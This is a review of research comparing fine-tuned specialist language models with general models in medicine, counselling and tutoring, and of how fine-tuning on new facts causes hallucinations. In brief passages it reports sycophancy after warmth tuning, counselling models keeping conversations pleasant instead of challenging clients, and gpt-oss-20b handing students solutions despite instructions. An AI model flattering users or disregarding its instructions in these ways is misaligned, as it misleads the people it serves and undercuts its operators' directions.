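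Changing only the prompt could reverse a result. With three worked examples, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its exam comparisons with Llama 2 70B and lost 36.4%. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one dataset, the two models' best prompts used different worked examples but otherwise differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

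Some of the papers that introduced the models in this study compared their medical model only with models of a different size or design. None of the papers tested whether the gains were statistically significant.

#### Where medical training did help

With three worked examples in the prompt, BioMistral-7B beat its parent on 46.2% of the exam datasets and lost on none, although both models scored poorly. On clinical notes without worked examples, Clinical-Camel-70B won 87.5% of its comparisons and Med42-v1-70B won 75%. Their parent, Llama 2 70B, was a pretrained model that had not been trained to answer questions, so part of the medical models' advantage probably came from ordinary assistant training. When the prompt included three examples of how to answer, Clinical-Camel lost its advantage, but Med42-v1 still won on two of three datasets.

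Jeong and colleagues also used LoRA to train each medical model and its parent on the practice questions for each dataset. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6 points higher than their parents on exam-style questions. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. Both models in each pair did well on the notes after this training, although many had done badly before it. So for these models, training on a specific task was worthwhile, but earlier training on medical text added almost nothing.

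This is probably because the parent models' pretraining data already included much of the same text. Several public pretraining collections include PubMed articles. These experiments do not settle how far fine-tuning can add facts that the parent model doesn't have.

### A later test with research articles

Jeong and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on a harder task, using 534 questions collected from French exams in which medical students read a research article and judge its design, statistics and limitations. Most questions have more than one correct option, and the strictest measure gives credit only for choosing exactly the right set.

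| Medical model | Exact answers | General model | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 28% | Gemma 3 27B | 27% |
| II-Medical-8B | 13% | Qwen3-8B | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained for medical reasoning | 11% | Qwen2.5-3B | 10% |

The medical model II-Medical-8B did significantly worse than Qwen3-8B, and no other difference was statistically significant. Google's MedGemma is a more serious product than most of the medical models in the earlier study, so its lead of only one point is a disappointment for supporters of fine-tuning. But Bonzi and colleagues used the same prompt for every model, which Jeong and colleagues had shown can distort a comparison in either direction. The test also covers only reading research, and MedGemma may do better at other medical work.

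Two other changes affected scores more than medical training did. Removing the article lowered the models' scores by 5 to 15 points. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its score from 19% to 35%, above that of every medical model in the table, though those models answered without reasoning first.

### Counselling

Large general models also know the textbook content of counselling. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (Zeng, 2025) contains 2,252 multiple-choice questions modelled on the US exam for counsellors, which has a pass mark of about 70%. GPT-4o scored 94.4% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 91.2%. Llama 3.1 8B only just passed, with 73.7%, so the argument that general models already know the field is weaker for small models. Four other small models all scored exactly 26.2%, the same score a program would get by choosing the same option every time, which suggests a fault in the test set-up.

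These scores measure knowledge of counselling, but supporters of specialist training say general models lack the ability to practise it. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to practice, using 500 simulated clients built from published Chinese counselling cases. Ten psychologists talked with the simulated clients and wrote rules to make them behave more like real ones. For example, a distrustful client should at first reject the counsellor's suggestions. Six models then held conversations with the clients, and GPT-4o graded the transcripts on three scales that psychologists use to assess human counsellors.

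| Model | Specialist training | Relationship with client (1 to 5) | Empathy (−3 to +3) | Counselling skills (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeChat | Yes | 3.26 | 1.44 | 3.45 |
| CPsyCounX | Yes | 3.51 | 1.68 | 3.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 3.51 | 1.63 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 3.59 | 1.70 | 3.78 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.62 | 1.59 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 3.96 | 2.10 | 4.39 |

DeepSeek-R1, a general model that reasons before it replies, came first on all three scales by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it often worked out what lay behind a client's statements before choosing a technique. CPsyCounX showed more empathy than GPT-4o, and specialist training may have helped. But the two counselling models had the lowest scores for counselling skills, including the part that measures helping a client to change. Most of the models tended to keep the conversation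 pleasant when they should have pointed out a contradiction in what a client had said.

MeChat and CPsyCounX were early specialist models, and Wang and colleagues did not test the base models they were built on. The results therefore show that a strong general model was the better choice in 2025, but not that counselling data had made the specialists worse. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern among older counselling models, but their own newer model, PsyLLM, beat GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also one of the models it graded in *CARE-Bench*, so its grades warrant some caution. On a sample of 100 conversations, its agreement with two psychologists averaged 0.72.

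### Tutoring

Specialist training can also teach a model the wrong skills. In *CSTutorBench*, Lane and Kageler (2026) tested 11 models as tutors for children aged about 11 to 14 who program a virtual robot by joining blocks on a screen. Each model received a child's question and program, and a good reply was a short hint that left the child to find the error. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies on eight criteria, and a human reviewer checked its scores.

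Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model specialised for writing code, scored 52% of the available points. Two general models from the same family, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and Qwen3.6 with 35 billion, scored 79% and 78%. On the criterion for giving a hint without the solution, Qwen3-Coder scored 44% and the two general models scored 69% each. This criterion applied to only eight questions, so the gap is four points out of 16.

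Qwen3-Coder wrote long, technical replies suited to a professional programmer. The general models came from newer generations of the family, which may account for some of their lead. The result is not evidence against training a model on tutoring, since Qwen3-Coder's developers had trained it to write programs. It is a reason for a school not to choose a model just because it is named after the subject.

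Lane and Kageler also compared two prompts. The first gave the models about 50 words of teaching instructions, and the second gave about 400, including facts about the robot and advice to praise what worked before discussing the error. Ten of the 11 models improved with the longer prompt, by an average of 11.2 points, while Qwen3-Coder lost 1.5 points. These gains may overstate the longer prompt's benefit, because the researchers wrote it after seeing the models' mistakes on the same 17 questions.

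Even the longer prompt did not work on every general model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 6% for withholding the solution, despite clear instructions. Lane and Kageler attribute this to a "helpfulness compulsion", probably a result of its training as an assistant. Perczel and colleagues made the same complaint about general models as tutors. But with the same prompt, Gemma 4 31B scored 81% for withholding the solution and 89% overall, so the problem depends on which general model a school chooses.

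### Fine-tuning and retrieval

For questions of fact, a developer can often choose between training a model on the facts and retrieving them. The results from *CareMedEval* suggest that supplying a document can help more than training. Having the article raised scores by 5 to 15 points, while medical training raised them by at most one point. The comparison is indirect, and it favors retrieval because the researchers supplied the right article, which a real system would have to find.

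A developer could also combine fine-tuning with retrieval by tuning the model that reads the retrieved documents. Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 and Mixtral in *Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?*. They tuned each model on 200, 500 or 1,000 question-answer pairs about biomedicine, general knowledge or research papers on language technology. A search system then gave the tuned and original models five passages for each test question. An LLM judge scored the answers for accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5.

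The tuned models almost always did worse than the original models, and at best tied with them. In the worst case, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 4.38 to 3.14 and its completeness from 4.55 to 2.35 after training on 200 examples. More data did not reliably help. On the research papers, Mixtral's accuracy was 4.04 after 500 examples and 3.28 after 1,000.

Completeness fell further than accuracy, perhaps because the models had learned to give shorter answers and the judge marked these down. Barnett and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used small datasets and tried few training settings. They acknowledge that differences in prompts and search methods could have affected the results. Their experiment shows that careless fine-tuning can harm a model that relies on retrieved documents. It does not compare a tuned model without documents to a general model with them.

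### The case for small tuned models

Supporters of fine-tuning reply that most of these tests use poor examples of it. Public medical models are mostly small, and their developers trained them largely on articles that were probably already in the original general models' training data. A hospital's records or a tutoring company's transcripts are different, because no general model has been trained on them. Jeong and colleagues accept that newer medical models might do better, and that their multiple-choice tests leave out open-ended work such as answering patients' questions or writing discharge instructions.

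The medical results may not apply to all specialist training. The studies in which fine-tuning improved tutoring and counselling used examples of good replies, or preferences between replies, to change how the model behaved. None of the medical comparisons tested that kind of training. Their results still put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that more medical text will make a strong model more accurate.

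Supporters also point out that many organisations cannot use the strongest general models. A hospital may be unable to send patients' data to an outside company. Lane and Kageler give similar reasons for schools, which have to protect children's privacy, have little money and often want control over the system. A model that runs on a school's own computers has to be small, and training can improve small models more than it improves large ones. Yang and colleagues' English tutor, with only 4 billion parameters, was competitive with much larger models.

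The best prompting methods are also expensive. Medprompt needs five long answers per question, and o1-preview cost more to run than GPT-4o. For a service that answers thousands of similar questions a day, a small tuned model that answers each question once could be much cheaper.

A small local model doesn't have to be fine-tuned, however. In *CSTutorBench*, the untuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 ranked second of 11 models with only a 400-word prompt, ahead of a general model with 120 billion parameters. A school considering fine-tuning would need to know whether it could improve on that result, a comparison Lane and Kageler leave for future work.

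## The view that fine-tuning improves manner and lowers accuracy

Some researchers think that a model trained on professional conversations usually picks up their manner, such as their length, their tone and how much they leave to the student, but gives less reliable answers. A school that tunes its own model could then end up with a tutor that asks better questions but makes more mistakes. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, similarly argues that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the form of tutoring but not how to weigh competing goals. It cites work by Sonkar and colleagues in which training on student-tutor dialogue reduced factual accuracy and reasoning.

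### A programming tutor made from GPT-4o

The clearest example is GuideLM, a tutor for beginners in the programming language C (Ross, Kansal and colleagues, 2025, *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education*). GuideLM explains error messages inside a compiler, the program that turns a student's code into something a computer can run. Earlier versions used untuned OpenAI models, which gave complete solutions in 48% of cases despite instructions not to.

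The researchers started with about 13,000 questions and answers from the forum of an introductory programming course. Five senior teaching assistants each read a random sample of 500. They kept an answer only if it was correct, made sense on its own and helped the student without handing over a working fix. Of these 2,500 pairs, 528 (21%) passed, 53% were unsuitable, and 25% were about other matters, such as course administration. GPT-4o corrected the grammar and formatting of the 528 pairs, and the researchers used them to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with SFT. The two tuned models cost $250 in total.

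The researchers sampled 400 student errors. Half were compile-time errors, which the compiler finds before the program runs, and half were run-time errors, which appear while it runs. The two tuned models and the two models they were tuned from each explained every error, using the same prompt to act as a tutor and write no code. Three academics who knew the course judged the explanations without being told which model wrote them. They answered nine yes-or-no questions about each explanation and ranked the four explanations of each error from best to worst.

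The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed after tuning, in percentage points.

| Judgement | GPT-4o, compile-time | GPT-4o, run-time | GPT-4o mini, compile-time | GPT-4o mini, run-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of words | +57.2 | +58.4 | +56.6 | +59.2 |
| Too helpful | −4.8 | −12.7 | −31.7 | −16.2 |
| Socratic guidance (ideas to think about instead of solutions) | +5.5 | +10.6 | +10.3 | +25.4 |
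| Contains an inaccuracy | +19.3 | +25.4 | +28.3 | +30.3 |
| Conceptually accurate | −9.0 | −18.3 | −13.8 | −19.7 |
| Gives correct suggestions | −11.0 | −21.8 | −20.0 | −31.7 |
| Explanation is complete | −17.9 | −33.8 | −28.3 | −45.8 |

The paper's abstract understates this as "a slight reduction in general accuracy". The smallest loss in the accuracy rows is 9 points, and inaccuracies became at least 19 points more common in every column. For run-time errors, the tuned GPT-4o mini gave correct suggestions 32 points less often than the original model.

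The figures have some weaknesses. They fit samples of about 145 compile-time and 142 run-time errors. They can't come from 200 of each, because any share of 200 is a multiple of half a percentage point. The smaller samples are still large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the rise in inaccuracies. The academics practised together on twelve responses, then each graded a separate subset, so nobody knows how far they agreed. The same academic ranked all four explanations of each error, so a strict grader would not have put one model at a disadvantage. But a grader who particularly liked short answers would have favoured the tuned models throughout their subset.

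### Why the less accurate tutor won

The tuned GPT-4o still came first more often than any other model, for 44.6% of compile-time errors and 32.6% of run-time errors. Four equally good models would each come first about 25% of the time. The academics ranked the explanations by a single overall judgement, and by far the largest change was in economy of words, so the shorter of two correct explanations could win. First-place counts also don't show how badly a model does when it loses. Accuracy probably did affect the rankings, since the tuned model came first less often on run-time errors, where its accuracy had fallen further.

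A small invented example shows how the winner can depend on the weight given to accuracy. A student's program crashes because a loop runs one step past the end of a list. The parent model explains this correctly in four long paragraphs that all but give away the fix. The tuned model asks the student in two sentences to check where the loop stops, but misstates the length of the list. A grader gives the parent 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for manner, and gives the tuned model 6 and 9. If w is the weight on accuracy,

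overall score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × manner

| Weight on accuracy | Parent model | Tuned model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.5 | 8.1 | Tuned |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 | Tuned |
| 80% | 8.0 | 6.6 | Parent |

The two models tie when accuracy has 62.5% of the weight. The same calculation can be done with GuideLM's results for GPT-4o on compile-time errors. If manner means economy of words, the gain of 57.2 points outweighs the 19.3-point rise in inaccuracies until accuracy has about 75% of the weight. If manner means Socratic guidance, the gain is only 5.5 points, and the parent model scores higher overall once accuracy has more than about 22% of the weight.

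A weighted average also assumes that a good manner can make up for a mistake. That may be reasonable for advice on a beginner's program, because the student can rerun it to see whether the advice worked. It is a poor assumption for advice about a drug dose or a course deadline, where manner should matter only once the facts are right.

### Advice learned from an anxiety forum

Fine-tuning does not always improve a model's manner, either. In *From Reddit to Generative AI*, Kursuncu, Padhi and colleagues (2025) tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on conversations from the Reddit forum r/Anxiety. They kept only posts with at least one comment that scored above four (upvotes minus downvotes), which left 26,450 posts. They used 21,000 of these to train the models to reply as forum members had.

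Two evaluators with clinical experience then judged 1,400 replies, 350 from each model, tuned or untuned, and a third evaluator settled their disagreements. The table gives the percentage of replies with each quality.

| Quality | GPT-3.5 | Tuned GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Tuned Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical and relevant | 85.7% | 52.2% | 92.3% | 68.6% |
| Empathetic | 94.1% | 70.4% | 100% | 89.5% |
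| Sympathetic | 42.7% | 10.1% | 25.6% | 11.4% |
| Free of toxic language | 100% | 95.9% | 100% | 98.1% |

Kursuncu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the quality of the writing. It made GPT-3.5's writing simpler, lowering the reading level from between the eighth and ninth US school grades to the sixth. Llama 2's writing changed less. But GPT-3.5's score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer, fell from −0.81 to −1.03. The paper reports this drop as a 27% improvement, although higher scores are better.

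An automatic toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.10 to 0.19 for Llama 2. These scores are still low, but a rude reply matters more when the reader is anxious. The models also became worse at reflecting back what a person had told them, a basic counselling skill. GPT-3.5's score for this fell from 0.24 to 0.07.

The two evaluators agreed on about 70% of replies when judging empathy and sympathy, but on only 49.7% when judging whether replies were practical and relevant, so the first row of the table is uncertain. Both models date from 2023, and the study did not measure factual accuracy. It mainly shows that fine-tuning made the models write more like people on a forum, with plainer language, less sympathy and occasional rudeness. Training on examples improves a model's manner only if the examples are better than what the parent model already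 writes.

### Whether short answers cause the errors

GuideLM's replies became much shorter, which could explain why fewer of them were complete. The increase in mistakes is harder to explain, since shorter replies make fewer claims. One possible reason is that GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage and works out a problem as it writes, so a model trained to answer briefly may name a cause before it has reasoned enough to identify it.

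*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes tutor models trained both to solve problems correctly and to imitate students' typical mistakes. The models' accuracy on correct solutions rose from 93% to 98% when the training examples showed each step of the solution, but fell when the examples left out the steps.

Short training answers can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *InstructReplay* (2026), the training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the parent models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340. Across 60 tuned models, those whose replies shrank most tended to lose the most accuracy on an instruction-following test, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match). Some losses on other tests were partly due to the format of the answers. On a set of reasoning problems,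 the share of answers the marking software could not read rose from 6% to 45%, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean the models knew less.

Researchers can test the effect of brevity without any training by asking for short answers in the prompt. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, did this with 17 models, and 11 became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%, perhaps because correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. But Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that large models gained 26 points when told to be brief. However, Hakim tested this only on problems chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones, so the gain may not apply to ordinary questions.

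*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) separates the effect of length from that of other changes in manner. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing their content, then tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses. On factual and medical questions, the tuned models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

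The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length. So a change of tone can reduce accuracy even when the training examples are meant to keep the same facts. The warm replies were only about a sixth shorter than the originals, though, and a larger cut could reduce accuracy further.

### Whether poor examples cause them

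GuideLM's teaching assistants removed the bad answers they found, but only one assistant read each question-answer pair. Tutors had written the remaining answers quickly on a forum, often knowing the student's course and assignment. Some answers may have contained facts new to GPT-4o, and training on such facts can itself lead a model to hallucinate.

Some of the same researchers later tried a cleaner source of training data. In *Narrowing the Gap*, Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 40,000 explanations of students' C errors. They asked for three short parts in each: what the error message means, what might have caused it, and a hint. They tuned three open-weight models on these explanations, and experienced teaching staff judged the models' explanations of 100 new errors. The table gives the percentage of explanations that met each criterion before and after tuning.

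| Model | Correct | Nothing wrong or irrelevant | Complete | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% → 88% | 45% → 78% | 58% → 71% | 58% → 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% → 89% | 61% → 84% | 59% → 77% | 59% → 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% → 92% | 82% → 85% | 78% → 79% | 69% → 75% |

In the later study, the smaller models improved in both manner and accuracy, even though their training answers were short. This makes poor data a more likely explanation for GuideLM's losses but does not prove it, because the later study also had about 75 times as many examples, and its small parent models had more room to improve than GPT-4o did. Qwen3-32B, which was already as accurate as GPT-4.1, did not become more accurate.

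In this study, four experts graded the same 20 errors and agreed closely on whether an explanation was correct (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their agreement on whether it was Socratic was slightly worse than chance (−0.12). GuideLM's academics used a similar criterion for Socratic guidance, so the model's loss of accuracy is probably better established than its gain in Socratic guidance.

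Training on clean examples can still harm a model if their style is very different from its own. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B kept more of its ability on difficult science questions when it trained on its own rewrites of a set of responses than when it trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, also lowered the score, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model did almost no harm. These experiments trained character traits such as concern for animals, so they are only indirectly relevant to tutoring. But they suggest that even good forum answers might have harmed GPT-4o because busy human tutors write very differently from it.

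### Whether fine-tuning itself causes them

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues tuned GPT-4o and two open-weight models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and GPT-4o's changed little. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model a more concise style without making it less accurate. Yang and colleagues' English tutor also became briefer and more accurate after training that rewarded both.

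*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that specialising a model for teaching makes it worse at solving problems. It compares eight models, most of them from different families, so it can't isolate the effect of teaching data. The results for LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, also go against the claim. LearnLM had the highest score for solving problems (94%) and, when given a simple prompt, was first or joint first at guiding students.

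The GuideLM study lacked such controls. Ross and colleagues could have tuned GPT-4o on its own answers to the same 528 questions, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the tutors' answers. They could also have asked the untuned model to be brief. They instructed every model not to write code but gave no instruction about length, so one more sentence in the prompt might have produced the study's largest gain without tuning. When Lee Solano and colleagues asked for short, friendly explanations, the teaching staff ranked untuned GPT-4.1 above all the tuned models and judged 92% of its explanations correct.

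## Whether fine-tuning adds knowledge or changes how it is used

An expert's answer can teach a model a habit, a fact or both. When the tutor asks the student with the failed midterm about the drop deadline, the reply can teach the habit of asking, but it contains no fact that the parent model lacks. A reply that gives the deadline as 14 November adds a fact, because that date appears only in one university's calendar. Supporters of domain fine-tuning expect a model to learn both habits and facts, while people who prefer strong general models would leave the facts to pretraining and retrieval. To test who is right, researchers first have to find out what the parent model could answer before fine-tuning.

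### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked it short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

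| Category | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every prompt | Not needed | 24% |
| Half-known ("MaybeKnown" in the paper) | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 examples each and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. The test questions covered facts that were not in the training sets, so the model had to answer them from its pretraining. A tuned model that scored lower than another was making more mistakes on facts that the parent model could have supplied. Gekhman and colleagues call these mistakes hallucinations.

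### What happens as the model learns unknown facts

The model scored best on the test after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. A likely explanation for the delay is that the known examples all train the model to answer this kind of question briefly, and it can then produce answers it had already stored. Each unknown fact needs a new association, and learning where one village is doesn't help the model learn where another is. The size of the training steps doesn't explain the delay, because training makes the largest adjustments for tokens the model considers improbable, which should favor the unknown examples.

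If training stopped at the best pass, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them hardly changed the score. But the researchers also continued to 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in the set. With a half-unknown set, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best pass to 38.8%. Across all the training sets, a simple formula described the results well:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

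K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. If the model learns unknown facts amounting to a tenth of the set, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, a model trained on the locations of unfamiliar places could become worse at naming the founders of companies.

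Training on one category at a time gave the clearest contrast.

| Training examples | Test accuracy, best pass | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Half-known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

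After 50 training passes on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. Training on half-known facts worked better than training on highly known ones, so fine-tuning affected how reliably the model could produce what it had stored, as well as teaching it a format.

That test used one model and one-fact answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated it on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and found the same pattern in all three. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when the model trained only on known facts.

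### Why new facts damage old ones

A language model has attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of its factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained the two types of layer separately.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in the training set | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
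| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model how to answer the questions but almost none of the new facts. A developer can therefore change how a model answers without adding to its knowledge, at least for questions this simple.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also traced the damage to the feed-forward layers. They trained very small models (about 44 million parameters) on biographies of fictional people, then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models had lost much of what they had learned about the original people but had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training data, a method called replay, reduced the final loss but did not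 prevent the initial collapse.

That early collapse is hard to reconcile with the finding that stopping early avoids the harm. The difference may come from the data, since these small models had been trained only on biographies and every new person closely resembled the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that such resemblance greatly increases forgetting. When they taught a model that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, along with many similar facts, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the invented names with random identifiers, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. This is a problem for professional advice, because a new drug or course usually has a name much like the existing ones.

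### Which new facts do the most harm

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested whether some mixtures of new and old facts are worse than others. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them through continued pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to answer questions about these people.

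In one experiment, all the training questions about one attribute, such as majors, concerned people unknown to the model, while the questions about other attributes concerned known people. Accuracy on the majors of known people who were not in the fine-tuning data fell by more than half. When the training data included some known people's majors, accuracy declined slowly until unknown people's majors dominated. Without any known people's majors, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. A university that trained a model on its own deadlines, with no familiar facts of the same kind, would be close to this worst case.

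The errors spread mainly to tasks with similar wording. Training on facts the model did not know in one reasoning task reduced accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

Dang and colleagues found that the model had begun to give less weight to the person's name in the question, and that holding its attention layers steady reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues had found that attention patterns were stable. The two findings may be compatible, because attention depends on the output of earlier layers, including feed-forward layers.

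Two teams looked for remedies in larger models, and both found ones that worked better than simple replay had in small models. Dang and colleagues put the examples of known facts at the end of training. When these examples made up a fifth of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples throughout training helped less.

Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and continued on the full set with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities moved away from the copy's. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new ones as without the penalty. LoRA gave little protection against this loss.

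The losses were smaller on more ordinary data. Plain SFT on 15,000 general instructions and answers lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on held-out facts by 2.6 points. Self-distillation raised it by 3.1 points, and an LLM judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers slightly more often than the plain SFT model's.

### What medical questions taught

Outside such controlled experiments, it is hard to tell new knowledge from practice at answering, and *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that a higher score after SFT may reflect either. The medical benchmark in *M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) is a useful case because the researchers trained the same models separately on about 197,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them from Indian medical entrance exams, and on about 46,500 questions with free-text answers.

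The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on seven exam-style tests that the researchers kept out of training. The last column shows results for Meta's chat version of the same model, which had general assistant training but no medical tuning.

| Test | Untuned | Trained on free-text answers | Trained on multiple choice | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 38.1% | 40.8% | 59.6% | 54.3% |
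| Medical genetics | 49.0% | 49.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| College biology | 39.6% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 55.6% |
| College medicine | 35.3% | 37.6% | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| Anatomy | 40.7% | 38.5% | 54.1% | 44.4% |
| Professional medicine | 44.1% | 46.7% | 59.6% | 45.2% |
| Ophthalmology | 27.2% | 19.6% | 31.5% | 26.1% |

Multiple-choice training raised every score. Subramanian and colleagues attribute about 60% of the improvement to similar questions in the training data, but their appendix doesn't support so large a share. They checked three of the tests and found 12 newly correct answers to questions with a close counterpart in the training data. The 60% comes from seven of those questions, which were near-duplicates with the same answer. However, the accuracy figures imply that the tuned model gained at least 74 correct answers on those tests, so near-duplicates explain less than a tenth of the gain.

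On clinical knowledge, genetics and biology, the chat version achieved most of the medically tuned model's improvement without training on the medical questions, so much of the gain in those subjects probably came from learning to answer exam questions. On anatomy and professional medicine, the chat version barely improved on the untuned model. In those two subjects, the medical training probably did add knowledge or make existing knowledge easier to use, though it took a very large collection of questions.

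Free-text training had little effect on most of these tests. It raised one measure of how closely the model's answers matched the wording of the reference answers, but did not improve overall results on free-text questions from new sources. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned the expected form of an answer.

The average score on the 16 multiple-choice tests fell from 42.9% to 31.4% after free-text training, but this drop doesn't measure lost knowledge. The model scored 7.3% on one set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, so it must often have failed to answer in the required form.

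### Adding facts with much more text

Further training can in principle add facts, because fine-tuning uses the same next-token calculation as pretraining. But pretraining text repeats important facts in many wordings, while a technical manual usually states a fact once. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason that continued pretraining on such documents works poorly.

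The usual remedy is to have a language model rewrite the documents many times. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which paraphrases raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. In the same work, adding questions and answers during pretraining helped the model recall other facts, but adding them later, during instruction training, did not.

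In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven prompts to rewrite each document as case studies, discussions, teachers' explanations and other forms, then continued pretraining models on the results. They tested the models without giving them the original documents.

| Source documents | Model | Training text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5-7B | 120 million tokens | 31.3% | 91.3% |
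| 265 long passages | Llama 3 8B | 455 million tokens | 39.3% | 57.0% |
| 609 articles | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 million tokens | 60.9% | 86.6% |

The first row is strong evidence that a model can absorb new facts, but the training text was about 4,000 times as long as the passages. In the same setting, models trained on five rewrites of each passage scored 58.2%, and those trained on 27 scored 70.7%. The untuned model scored 91.4% when it had the right passage in its prompt, so even the training in the first row only matched what perfect retrieval would have achieved. These tests also cover only the material the models were taught, so they don't measure what the models forgot.

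Pulivarthi and colleagues propose a substitute for rewriting. They replace random words in the input with other words but still train the model to predict the original text. This gives the model many versions of each document with almost no extra work.

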